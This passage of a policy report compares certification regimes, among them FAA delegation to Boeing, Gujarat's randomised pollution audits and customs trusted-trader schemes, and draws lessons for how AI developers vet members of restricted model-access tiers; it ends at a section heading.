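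The FAA was supposed to keep new and safety-critical work for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the Boeing 737 MAX to the company. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. The delegated work came to include safety documents for MCAS, new software that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. In both crashes, false readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

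Some of Boeing's representatives had information that might have alerted the FAA:

- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
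- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function. Boeing feared that doing so would mean more certification work and more pilot training.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns within Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not take them to the FAA.

The committee acknowledges that not all of this broke FAA rules. The representatives' position discouraged them from speaking up even where the rules allowed it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

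The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "regulatory capture" at the FAA. Its strongest evidence is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, once over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and once over lightning protection on the 787. In a later survey of FAA safety staff, which only a quarter of them answered, 43 percent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49 percent believed it would not address safety concerns. But 71 percent thought their immediate manager supported safety, so the distrust seems directed mainly at senior leaders.

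The Department of Transportation's inspector general was more restrained in 2021, finding that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process but that the process had serious gaps. FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing aircraft models, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Boeing's arrangements also did not ensure that the staff doing delegated work were independent enough.

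Understaffing could explain why FAA engineers did not understand MCAS, but not why managers overruled experts who had already found a problem. Because those disputes concerned rudder cables and lightning rather than MCAS, the evidence that capture existed at the FAA is stronger than the evidence that it caused the crashes.

Delegation also has evidence in its favour. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, when the FAA was relying heavily on delegation. The committee thinks this success made both Boeing and the FAA complacent.

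### What changed at the FAA

In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring changes at the FAA and more staff in the division that oversees Boeing, as airfreight.news reported. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations from the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office lists two as still open, including one to update the rule on changes to existing aircraft models.

The FAA had also taken back the narrower task of issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished plane needs before delivery. It stopped Boeing from doing this for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. As of October 2024, it had still not set criteria for returning delegated authority.

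In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From 29 September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some MAX and 787 planes again, with Boeing and FAA staff taking alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). Boeing resumed issuing all certificates for these models on 20 July 2026. FAA (2026) explains that eight months of data had shown similar findings on production quality in Boeing's weeks and the FAA's. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that the agency also raised its monthly limit on MAX production from 38 to 47 planes. It had imposed the limit after a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024.

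Alternating weeks gave the FAA a useful comparison, because both sides were checking planes from the same production lines. If Boeing's staff had overlooked defects, their weeks should have produced fewer findings. But everyone knew whose week it was, and Boeing had good reason to be careful during a trial. The FAA announcement gives no figures, so outsiders cannot judge how close the results were. The trial also covered only the last check on each finished plane, so it does not show that Boeing's representatives would now report a design flaw like MCAS to the FAA.

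### A regulator with its own laboratories

Public certifiers can have conflicts of interest too. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the US select-agent programme, and both also run laboratories that the programme regulates.

GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) found that the programme let some agencies oversee their own laboratories, which could create conflicts of interest. GAO considers independence a key element of effective oversight, and it recommended 11 actions to improve the programme. CIDRAP's *GAO calls for better oversight of high-containment labs* reports that GAO also found understaffing and too little focus on the riskiest activities. Hiring more inspectors would ease the workload but would not remove the potential conflict of interest, because some would still be inspecting their own department's laboratories.

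An earlier GAO audit found possible favouritism in how the programme handled cases of incomplete inactivation, in which material that a laboratory had treated to make a pathogen harmless was still dangerous. HSToday reported that the programme referred cases at various laboratories for further investigation and enforcement, but not two that occurred in 2014 at HHS, its parent department. The programme had no consistent written criteria for handling incidents, so an auditor can't tell whether it was protecting HHS or was simply inconsistent.

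### Changing who pays the auditor

A third option is an outside auditor, but the auditor also has a conflict of interest if the company it checks chooses and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to reduce this conflict in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row and could lose its licence for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 ($800). Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

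The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under new rules and left the others in the existing system. The new rules worked as follows:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to pay for real measurements and leave a small profit.
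3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories in the old system. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups:

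| | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings that were just under the limit when the colleges measured | 19% | 14% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

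The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28 percent. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The reduction was statistically significant for water pollution but not for air pollution. Its average size also depends partly on a few very dirty factories in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

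The experiment cannot show which rule mattered most, because all of them applied to the same factories. Auditors' reported readings jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own. But Duflo and colleagues expect the rules to depend on each other. A factory that can choose its auditor will look for a lenient one, however high the fee. The regulator also has to act on honest reports. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10 percent of these factories in the year before the study, so they had reason to fear a bad report.

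The regulator approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 but did not introduce them until January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the study. According to J-PAL, software now assigns the auditors, so neither they nor officials can choose who audits whom.

### Conflicts of interest in AI access tiers

An AI developer that runs an access tier certifies its own customers. It earns money from those it admits, but other people bear much of the harm if one of them misuses the model.

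Suppose admitting a company would create $400,000 a year in benefits, of which $300,000 is the developer's profit. The company has a 0.5 percent chance of misusing the model, which would cause $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $500,000, so the developer should refuse. But if lawsuits and lost business would cost the developer only $20 million, its expected loss is $100,000, and it would gain $200,000 on average by admitting the company.

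The same incentives can make a developer too strict with applicants who bring in little money. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may protect millions of people but pay for only one subscription. Reviewing the volunteer's application properly could cost the developer more than the subscription brings in.

Competition gives certifiers another reason to refuse access. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell security products, so a start-up with a rival product may have to ask a competitor for access and describe its plans in the application. A slow decision could hurt the start-up as much as a refusal.

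Developers may also favour partners and governments. Google's priority for governments and Anthropic's automatic transfer of Glasswing members to its highest tier are defensible, since governments protect important systems and Anthropic had already selected the members. But a developer that wants government contracts, or needs permission to serve foreign customers, will find it hard to question a government agency's application. Every applicant, including a government body, should have to name its users and describe the work they will do.

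There is no well-documented case of a developer admitting or refusing an applicant for commercial reasons, but developers publish so little about their decisions that outsiders would probably not detect one.

Developers have a good case for making these decisions themselves. They know what their models can do, see how members use them and can close an account within minutes. They change their models too often for a slow outside body to keep up. An attack carried out with their model would also damage their reputation. Anthropic's pause on general release shows that a developer will sometimes give up sales for safety.

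Boeing could have made most of these arguments. Its engineers knew the MAX better than the FAA did, and it stood to lose heavily if the plane crashed. Regulators had grounded the MAX for 18 months by the time the House committee reported. Boeing's managers faced the prospect of such losses and still did not pass on what their staff knew. Reputation may restrain AI developers even less, because an exploit can be harder to trace to the model that helped write it than a crashed plane is to its manufacturer.

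A developer can reduce the conflict by keeping reviewers out of the sales department and never tying their pay to revenue. Managers who overrule a reviewer should have to record why, whether they are admitting or refusing the applicant. Reviewers also need a way to contact someone outside the company directly, which Boeing's representatives lacked in practice. If an applicant competes with the developer, an outside reviewer should make the decision, and the developer's product teams should not see the application.

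### Choosing a certifier

The decision could also move to another body. Each alternative has its own conflict:

| Certifier | Main advantage | Main weakness | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the model and can act at once | Profits from members and may compete with applicants | Outside re-checks of its decisions |
| Industry body | Can apply one set of rules to several developers | Depends on the developers for money, and could exclude newcomers | A board with a majority from outside the industry |
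| Paid independent auditor | Has no model to sell | Wants the developer to hire it again | Random assignment and pay from a common pool |
| Public regulator | Can demand evidence and impose penalties | May be slow or understaffed, and its government may use the models itself | Separation from the agencies that use the models |

An industry body would be useful for setting common definitions and running shared identity checks, but it is a poor choice for making final admission decisions because all the developers funding it gain when large customers are admitted easily. An independent auditor avoids this conflict only if the developer cannot choose the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment showed.

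The US government already has a conflict like the one in the select-agent programme. It uses Mythos itself, and wider access could reportedly interfere with that use. A regulator in that position might turn applicants down so that its colleagues in government keep enough computing power.

Three proposals in Congress would each create an AI regulator within the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None was law in early December. All three would set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. These powers concern models rather than a developer's choice of customers, but they could affect access tiers indirectly:

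- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. If the final law allowed conditions on approval, the regulator could insist on sound vetting for restricted versions.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The government would employ them, which is an improvement on Boeing's representatives. They could still come to see things as the company does, so the regulator should rotate them between developers.
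- The same draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This would shift some of the harm back to the developer, but might not cover a member's deliberate attack.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so a regulator would have less to hold a developer to.

The Commerce Department is also meant to promote American business, so the new regulator, like customs, would sit in an organisation with two aims. Congress should require the regulator to report on safety separately from the industry's growth.

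For now, developers should keep making routine admission decisions while outsiders check a sample of them. Developers would pay a fixed fee into a common pool, and a regulator or an independent trustee would assign auditors at random. For capabilities that could cause mass harm, the developer should also need an outside body's agreement before admitting anyone.

The re-checks need not take much staff time. Suppose a developer makes 3,000 admission decisions a year and auditors repeat 5 percent of them, chosen at random. At 10 hours each, the 150 re-checks would take 1,500 hours, about one reviewer's working year. If 5 percent of the developer's decisions were wrong, the auditors would expect to find seven or eight errors, enough to reveal a general problem but not to catch most bad admissions. They should therefore also examine every case where a manager overruled a reviewer.

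Auditing an admission is harder than repeating a pollution reading, because two careful reviewers can disagree about an applicant. Auditors should start with questions that have a right answer, such as whether the client in a reference exists, whether the developer contacted it, and whether the applicant met the published rules. They should check refusals the same way. Otherwise, an honest applicant would have to prove alone that the developer refused access to protect its own product.

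## Whether certification improves compliance

Certification may help a company's goods cross borders faster, lead the company to protect them better, and reduce the number of offences it is involved in. Evidence of faster trade doesn't show that security has improved or offences have fallen, though supporters of trusted-trader schemes sometimes treat it as if it did. A customs authority could speed up a company's trade just by no longer opening its containers, whatever was inside them.

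Researchers have mostly measured speed and cost. In *Diving deeper in performance indicators*, dos Santos Marques, Kondrashova and Morini collected the measures used in published studies of cross-border trade and compared them with Brazil's rules for authorised economic operators. The published measures include clearance times, fees, paperwork and port quality, but not the number of offences.

### What the customs studies found

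Several of the studies come from Japan's National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies. *Analyzing the Impact of the Authorized Economic Operator (AEO) Program in Indonesia* (Irfan, 2024) summarises three of them: Ballestero (2023) on Brazil, Wanjiru (2022) on Kenya and Prasongnijjakij (2017) on 217 countries. Irfan, an Indonesian customs official, also analyses Indonesian importers.

Three other studies use larger trade datasets. *Do AEO Programs Facilitate Trade?* (Dincer and Tekin-Koru, 2018) covers the 57 states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, *Trust No One?* (Carballo, Schaur and Volpe Martincus, 2016) covers Mexico, and *VIP Pass to Markets* (Emlinger and Guimbard, 2024) covers France.

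| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ballestero, Brazil | Members and other companies, before and after certification | Members' imports grew more, by 14.8%; weight and taxes collected also rose, and clearance was faster |
| Wanjiru, Kenya | Members and other companies | Members had faster clearance, higher declared values and more trade |
| Irfan, Indonesia | Importers with and without the status, 2014–2023 | Members' imports were about 35% higher |
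| Prasongnijjakij, 217 countries | Countries with and without a scheme | No statistically significant effect on border efficiency |
| Dincer and Tekin-Koru, Organisation of Islamic Cooperation | Trade among 132 countries, 2000–2017 | No significant effect on trade |
| Carballo and colleagues, Mexico | The same company's exports with and without the status | Fewer inspections, faster clearance and more exports |
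| Emlinger and Guimbard, France | Companies before and after certification, 2008–2018 | More exports, but only to markets with non-tariff measures |

None of these results covers smuggling, false declarations or improvements in members' security. The Brazilian figure for taxes comes closest to measuring compliance, but a company that imports more will normally owe more tax even if it is no more honest. To measure honesty, customs would have to audit a sample of declarations and compare the tax each company paid with the tax it owed.

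The Mexican study is the most careful about cause and effect. Fast-growing exporters may be more likely to apply, so some of the growth seen in a simple comparison might have happened without the scheme. To address this, Carballo and colleagues looked at companies that were certified partway through a year and compared each company's exports with and without certification in that year. They also repeated the test as if companies had joined one or two years earlier, to check that the benefit did not appear before certification. The Inter-American Development Bank, which published the study, puts the gain in members' export growth at 1.8 to 2.8 percentage points between 2012 and 2014.

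Members exported more, largely because customs inspected them less and cleared their goods faster. Emlinger and Guimbard found something similar in France, where certification raised exports only for products that faced non-tariff measures, such as health or technical standards, in the destination country. They conclude that certification cuts the administrative cost of proving that goods meet those standards. Both studies are good evidence that membership benefits exporters, but customs grants fewer inspections as one of those benefits, so the lower inspection rate isn't evidence that members comply better.

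The Indonesian result is weaker. Irfan removed the largest 5 percent of import values from the data, which probably excluded many certified companies, since they tend to be large. The sample included at most 73 certified companies in any year, although Indonesia had certified 161 by 2023. One table also shows 49 certified companies in 2014, a year before Indonesia granted its first certificates, so it is unclear how the study determined which companies were certified. The estimate of 0.35 is on a logarithmic scale, so it corresponds to an increase of about 42 percent, not the 35 percent Irfan reports.

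Dincer and Tekin-Koru got different results depending on how they compared countries. In data for 2017 alone, having a trusted-trader scheme was associated with nearly three times as much trade, after allowing for distance, language and the size of each economy. But countries that trade heavily may be more likely to set up a scheme. When Dincer and Tekin-Koru followed the same pairs of countries from 2000 to 2017, the apparent gain disappeared. They estimated that trade fell by 13 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 31 percent to a rise of about 9 percent.

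That range is consistent with a modest benefit. Many of the schemes were also too small to affect a country's total trade, whatever their effect on members. Azerbaijan's had two certified companies in 2018, while Morocco's had 439.

### Evidence on security practice

There is less evidence on whether members protect their cargo better. CTPAT importers reported spending more on security after joining, but that does not show that the spending worked. In 2005 GAO asked CBP to develop measures of what the scheme achieves, and in 2008 it found that CBP still had no measure that could show whether members' security had improved. In 2026 GAO was still asking for goals and measures based on results. It warned that better measures might show no drop in members' involvement in incidents, in which case CBP should not be lowering their risk scores.

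CBP's validations could supply some of this evidence. If specialists tested the same security measures at the first visit and again four years later, CBP could see how many members had improved and how many had got worse. The tests would have to be the same both times, and at least some would have to be unannounced. Many other schemes could not make this comparison. Only three of eight schemes that responded to Dincer and Tekin-Koru's survey regularly re-validated their members.

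### The 1 percent figure

CTPAT members account for over half of US imports by value, but they were involved in about 1 percent of US cargo security incidents from fiscal year 2020 to 2024. Most of the apparent difference in incident rates between members and non-members disappears under closer examination. The raw figures imply that non-members had about 100 times as many incidents per dollar of imports, but GAO does not draw that conclusion.

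The next table recalculates the comparison from GAO's figures. Every row assumes that members account for 51 percent of imports by value, their share in fiscal year 2023. The last row also assumes, for illustration, that CBP is a quarter as likely to find an offence in a member's cargo as in a non-member's.

| Incidents counted | Members' share | Non-members' incidents per dollar of imports, relative to members' |
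|---|---|---|
| All incidents, 2020–2024 | 1% | 100 times |
| Without express shipments, 2020–2024 | 5% | 18 times |
| Without express shipments, 2024 only | 9% | 11 times |
| Without express shipments, 2024 only, adjusted for fewer inspections | 28% | 3 times |

Express consignments, the door-to-door parcels that courier companies carry, made up 81 percent of all incidents. A parcel with one counterfeit handbag counts as one incident, and so does a container of cocaine. Parcels are numerous and mostly cheap, so they add far more to the number of incidents than to the value of imports. GAO's list of CTPAT member types has no category for express carriers, although a courier company could belong under another heading. The table puts members' share of the remaining incidents at 5 percent, on the assumption that none of the members' incidents involved express shipments. If some did, the share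 would be lower.

The figures for 2024 differ because CBP had by then widened its recording of members' incidents. The effect is clearest in sea cargo, where incidents on commercial ships rose by 8 percent between 2023 and 2024, but those in which CBP recorded a member sea carrier rose from 37 to 417, or from under 2 percent of the total to about 18 percent. Members' conduct is unlikely to have changed that much in a year, so CBP had probably been leaving many of their incidents out of its log. If so, the five-year figure of 1 percent is too low.

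Missing reports lower the log's count, while duplicate entries raise it. The seizure records behind the count also leave out offences in which officers seized nothing. GAO did not examine the risk of fraud, so its figures do not show whether members understate the value of their goods to avoid duties.

Members' share of incidents also depends on how much of each kind of traffic they carry. Member rail carriers were involved in 208 of the 323 train incidents CBP recorded over the five years, or roughly 64 percent. This does not show that they are more dangerous than other railways, because they may run most of the trains that cross the border. If so, even very careful members would account for most of the incidents. To interpret the percentage, CBP would need to know how many of the trains belonged to members.

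For cargo in general, value is a poor substitute for the number of shipments, because a container of electronics may be worth a hundred times as much as one of garden chairs but can hide the same quantity of drugs. If members' shipments are worth three times as much as other companies' on average, a threefold difference per dollar means no difference per shipment. The 1 percent figure is therefore compatible with members being much safer than other companies or no safer.

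### Why members may differ from other companies

Even an accurate comparison might reflect a selection effect, a difference between members and others that existed before certification and so was not caused by it. Suppose large companies have one offence per 1,000 shipments and small companies have four, and joining a scheme changes neither. If large companies send 80 percent of members' shipments and 20 percent of everyone else's, the rates are:

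- members: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 offences per 1,000 shipments
- non-members: 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4 offences per 1,000 shipments

Members appear to offend less than half as often, although certification has achieved nothing.

If a scheme expels every company it catches breaking the rules, the remaining members will also have clean records, even if joining made none of them more careful. Irfan mentions that Indonesian companies lose their certified status when they break customs rules. A fair study would keep counting those companies as members, because their offences happened after the scheme admitted them.

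Customs can use certification to decide whose cargo to inspect less even if the scheme only selects companies that were already careful. Members only need to carry a smaller share of illicit traffic than of all traffic. The certifier needs to know whether certification itself improves compliance when it claims that the scheme makes trade safer or asks members to spend money on new measures. It also needs to know this when it expands the scheme, because companies that join later may not resemble those that volunteered first.

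### What a fair comparison would need

A common way to deal with selection is to compare changes instead of levels. The researcher takes the change in members' results after they join and subtracts the change for similar companies that did not join:

effect = (members after − members before) − (others after − others before)

This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time. It assumes that members' results would have changed by the same amount as non-members' if they had not joined. Irfan and Ballestero used versions of it to study trade.

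The formula would give a false answer for offences, because joining a scheme also changes how often customs inspects a company's shipments. Suppose a company hides contraband in 10 of every 1,000 shipments, both before and after it joins. If customs inspects 8 percent of its shipments before certification and 2 percent afterwards, customs will find 0.8 offences per 1,000 shipments before and 0.2 after. If nothing changes for other companies, the formula will show a 75 percent fall in the member's offences, although its actual offence rate is the same.

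Customs would therefore have to inspect a random sample of members' and non-members' shipments at known rates and with equal thoroughness. It could still inspect other shipments as it liked, but the study would count only the random inspections. The inspectors should not know which companies are members, since they might search a trusted company's container less carefully.

The comparison group should also be companies that wanted to join the scheme. If customs has more qualified applicants than it can admit in one year, it could draw lots to decide who enters first and compare the two groups' compliance until the rest are admitted. Applicants would lose little, because many have to wait anyway. Where drawing lots is impossible, companies that join a year later are a better comparison than companies that never apply.

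The study should report offences per shipment and separate drug and weapons offences from minor trademark cases. It should also follow members beyond their first inspection, when they may have less reason to make an effort.

Brazil may soon have useful data on whether certification improves tax compliance. Its tax authority replaced the rules for its AEO scheme in April 2026, as Thomson Reuters' *New OEA* (2026) reports, and tied the scheme's highest compliance level to a company's tax-compliance rating. CIAT's *Brazil's new tax and customs compliance system* describes the scheme as one of three connected programmes, together with Sintonia, which classifies taxpayers, and Confia, which monitors them cooperatively. Researchers could track each company's rating before and after it joins the AEO scheme. They could not simply compare members' ratings with everyone else's, because a company needs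 a good rating to reach the highest level.

### Responsible Care

Some voluntary schemes outside customs offer better evidence, because the government measures pollution and accidents at both members and non-members. The American chemical industry's trade association started one of them, Responsible Care, in 1989 to improve the industry's poor public image. Members had to assess the risk of accidents, write emergency plans, train staff and inform people living nearby. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that the scheme set no level of safety that plants had to reach.

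King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared toxic chemical releases by members of a chemical industry self-regulation scheme with those of other chemical companies over time. It found no sign that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that such a scheme is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions, because companies can gain the reputation that comes with membership without doing the work.

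*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes three problems with industry self-regulation. The first is adverse selection, where the companies most eager to join are those whose reputations most need improving. The second is moral hazard, where a company makes less effort once it is certified because nobody checks. The third is free riding, where each company would like the others to pay for improving the industry's reputation, since all of them benefit from it.

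Adverse selection works in the opposite direction from the selection effect usually suspected in customs. If the worst polluters join, members can look worse than outsiders even when the scheme is helping them. King and Lenox therefore looked at how fast companies improved as well as how much they polluted. They also needed to compare members with outsiders. The whole industry was getting cleaner, so if they had studied only members, they would have credited Responsible Care with improvements that outsiders were making too. In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributes the industry-wide improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

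The industry's defenders replied that the scheme had changed since the study period. By 2002 it had a new management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later said the research had helped Responsible Care improve. According to the same article, more successful schemes tend to have pressure from governments or campaigners to discipline members, clear and impartial assessment, often by third parties, and a way to revise the rules. Responsible Care's reforms suggest that the industry accepted much of the criticism, and they do not contradict the original finding.

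### ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its effects on the environment. Like Responsible Care, it requires procedures but does not set pollution limits. A certified plant must set goals, assign responsibilities, keep records and correct failures. The main difference from Responsible Care is that an outside auditor visits the plant before it is certified and regularly afterwards.

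Potoski and Prakash (*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, 2005) studied several thousand American plants and found that ISO-certified plants spent less time violating air-pollution law than they would have without certification. To account for selection, they first estimated which kinds of plant were likely to be certified, then estimated the effect of certification. The study largely avoids the detection problem that affects CTPAT, because government inspectors recorded the violations and ISO certification does not in itself entitle a plant to fewer inspections.

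The result still depends on how well the model predicts who joins. A plant with a new and unusually conscientious manager might seek certification and reduce its violations in the same year, and the data might not show the manager's influence. The plants also choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that produced many false reports in Gujarat. An auditor with that conflict may still help a plant that wants to find its mistakes, but is much less useful for catching one that wants to hide something.

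### Performance Track and voluntary protection

Performance Track, run by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), resembled CTPAT more closely. It began in 2000 and grew to more than 500 facilities. Members promised to do more for the environment than the law required, and in return got public recognition, fewer inspections and some relief from regulation. *Obama expected to kill key Bush EPA program* (Shiffman, 2009) reported, as the agency was preparing to close the program, that it was supposed to admit only companies with excellent records.

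Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, found that members of the EPA's Performance Track program could not be shown to be top environmental performers. They stood out most for their willingness to engage with government and community groups. The EPA's inspector general had reported in 2007 that some members, but not all, performed better than average. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Are Voluntary Environmental Programs the Answer?* (The Regulatory Review) that the program never had any demonstrable success.

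Part of the trouble was that the EPA admitted individual facilities to the scheme, so a company with serious violations at one plant could still enrol another that was doing well. Coglianese criticised this in a newspaper article discussed by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that opposed the scheme. The criticism is fair if the public reads membership as a judgement on the whole company. It is weaker if the only benefit is fewer inspections at the plant that qualified, although shared managers may cause problems at both plants.

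The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a similar scheme, the Voluntary Protection Programs, which exempts workplaces with good safety systems from routine inspections. To qualify for the top level, a workplace normally needs injury rates below its industry's average. Members' rates are therefore low partly because OSHA selected them for low rates, so comparing them with the industry average does not show that the scheme prevented injuries.

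In *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), GAO found that the number of member sites had more than doubled in five years, to over 2,000. Some sites remained members although they no longer met the scheme's standards. Where workers had died, the files did not show what OSHA's staff had done to decide whether the site should remain a member. OSHA had not set goals or measures for judging whether the scheme worked. GAO found much the same weaknesses in CTPAT 17 years later, so they are not unique to customs.

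Deaths at work are a useful measure for schemes that exempt certified sites from routine inspections, because employers have to report deaths whether or not an inspector visits. Without those inspections, a missing guard rail could go unnoticed, but a fatal fall would still have to be reported. Customs has few such measures, since successful smuggling has no victim at the border who would report it.

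### Which design features go with improvement

The main schemes compare as follows, with the Gujarat pollution audits included because they are the only ones that researchers tested by random assignment:

| Scheme | What members have to show | Who checks | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, as first designed | Plans and procedures | Mostly the members themselves | No faster fall in toxic releases |
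| ISO 14001 | A working management system | Outside auditors whom the plant hires | Less time breaking air-pollution law |
| Performance Track | A good record and promises to go beyond the law | The EPA | Members not shown to be top performers |
| Voluntary Protection Programs | A safety system and low injury rates | OSHA | No adequate measure of the effect by 2009 |
| Gujarat audits, new rules | Pollution readings | Randomly assigned auditors, with re-checks | More truthful reports and less pollution |

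Outside checking is the feature most consistently linked to improvement. ISO 14001 and the original Responsible Care both mainly required procedures, but only ISO 14001, the one linked to improvement, included outside checks. In Gujarat, where factories already had outside auditors, making those auditors independent led them to report more honestly, and the factories then polluted less. A government agency ran Performance Track, but the program still could not show results, so having a public certifier is not enough.

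Sanctions probably matter too, but the evidence is less direct. King and Lenox inferred that sanctions matter from the failure of a scheme that had none, and did not compare it with an otherwise identical scheme that had them. In Gujarat, the regulator already punished polluters, so the experiment did not test what honest audits would achieve without sanctions.

It also helps to measure the result the scheme is supposed to improve. A pollution reading can show that a factory has failed even when its paperwork is excellent. CTPAT mainly checks procedures, such as how a company issues seals, and counts incidents in a way that makes members hard to compare with non-members. Procedures are still worth checking when failures are too rare to count, but the certifier should test whether they work, for example by sending a visitor without a badge to the warehouse door.

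We cannot tell from these five schemes how much each feature contributes, because the schemes differ in industry, country, decade and what the researchers measured. The Gujarat audits were also compulsory, so they show how to check companies honestly but not whether voluntary membership changes how companies behave. It would be reasonable to treat outside checks and credible sanctions as necessary for a scheme to work, but not to assume they are sufficient.

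### How far this applies to AI users

These findings apply best to organisations that want to follow the rules but are careless. A security firm that has to issue separate logins, revoke former employees' access and name someone to supervise its work may become safer, much as a factory might after an auditor finds a broken filter. OpenAI's requirement for a physical security key, for example, changes what members do, and OpenAI can confirm that each member has complied.

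An identity check sorts applicants, but alone it is unlikely to improve their behaviour, except by making them afraid of being caught. If an access tier relies mostly on identity checks, a low rate of misuse among members may show only that the developer chose them well. Choosing well is still valuable, since the developer needs to know whom it can trust. But the low rate gives no reason to expect that riskier applicants would become equally careful after joining.

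Certification may improve compliance least among independent researchers. ISO 14001 and CTPAT work through an organisation's managers, records and staff training, which a person working alone does not have. An AI developer can require a secure account and a defined project, but compliance will depend mostly on the researcher's own judgement.

The evidence applies least to people who join in order to cause harm. A factory expects to be operating next year, so the threat of losing its certificate or its electricity affects what it does today. A criminal who needs a single exploit may not care about losing access afterwards. None of the pollution schemes had to deal with members who joined in order to pollute. The developer still has to rely on vetting and access limits against deliberate offenders.

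Performance Track is a reason for AI developers to be careful about judging applicants by how trustworthy they seem. Developers will naturally know the researchers who speak at conferences, answer emails and take part in consultations. These researchers may be excellent members, but their sociability is not evidence that they protect their accounts. Reviewers should ask a helpful applicant for the same proof they would ask of a stranger.

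A developer has a large advantage over customs in measuring results, because it does not have to monitor members less than everyone else. It loses this advantage if it exempts members from data retention or tells reviewers to give members the benefit of the doubt.

Developers may also report the AI equivalent of faster trade, such as the number of software flaws that members have found and repaired. They should publish this number because it measures a real benefit, but it does not show that members misuse the model less than other people would. If a developer announces that members account for 1 percent of known misuse, readers should ask what share of all use members account for, how closely anyone reviewed that use, and whether the figure includes members whom the developer has since removed.

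## How to test an AI access tier

A developer has to start keeping records before it admits its first member, because it cannot reconstruct most of them later. GAO could not establish how often CBP had punished CTPAT members because CBP's files had missing and duplicate entries.

### What to record

| Record | Details to keep | Mistake this helps to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Type of applicant, country, tier requested, earlier attempts | Counting one persistent applicant as several |
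| Refusals | The rule that applied and the result of any appeal | Treating every refusal as an offender caught |
| Decision times | Dates of application and decision, including cases still open | Reporting an average that leaves out the slowest cases |
| Active members | Who used the tier each month, and when members joined and left | Dropping removed members, so that the rest look better |
| Amount of use | Sessions, users and tokens for each capability | Treating a heavy user and an idle one as equal |
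| Sessions reviewed | Whether software flagged the session or a random draw picked it | Presenting the results for flagged sessions as typical |
| Confirmed misuse | Type, seriousness and how the developer found out | Giving a minor breach the same weight as an attack |
| Suspensions and reinstatements | Reasons, dates and any later incidents | Overlooking a member that offends again after its return |

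A session here means one user's connected requests on a single task. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and counting them shows how unevenly members use a tier. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month in its cybersecurity work, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, but a count of members would give it the same weight as a clinic that logs in twice a year. Token counts can also overstate how much work is done, since an agent that keeps rereading the same files uses many tokens while doing little.

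### Why flagged sessions cannot give a misuse rate

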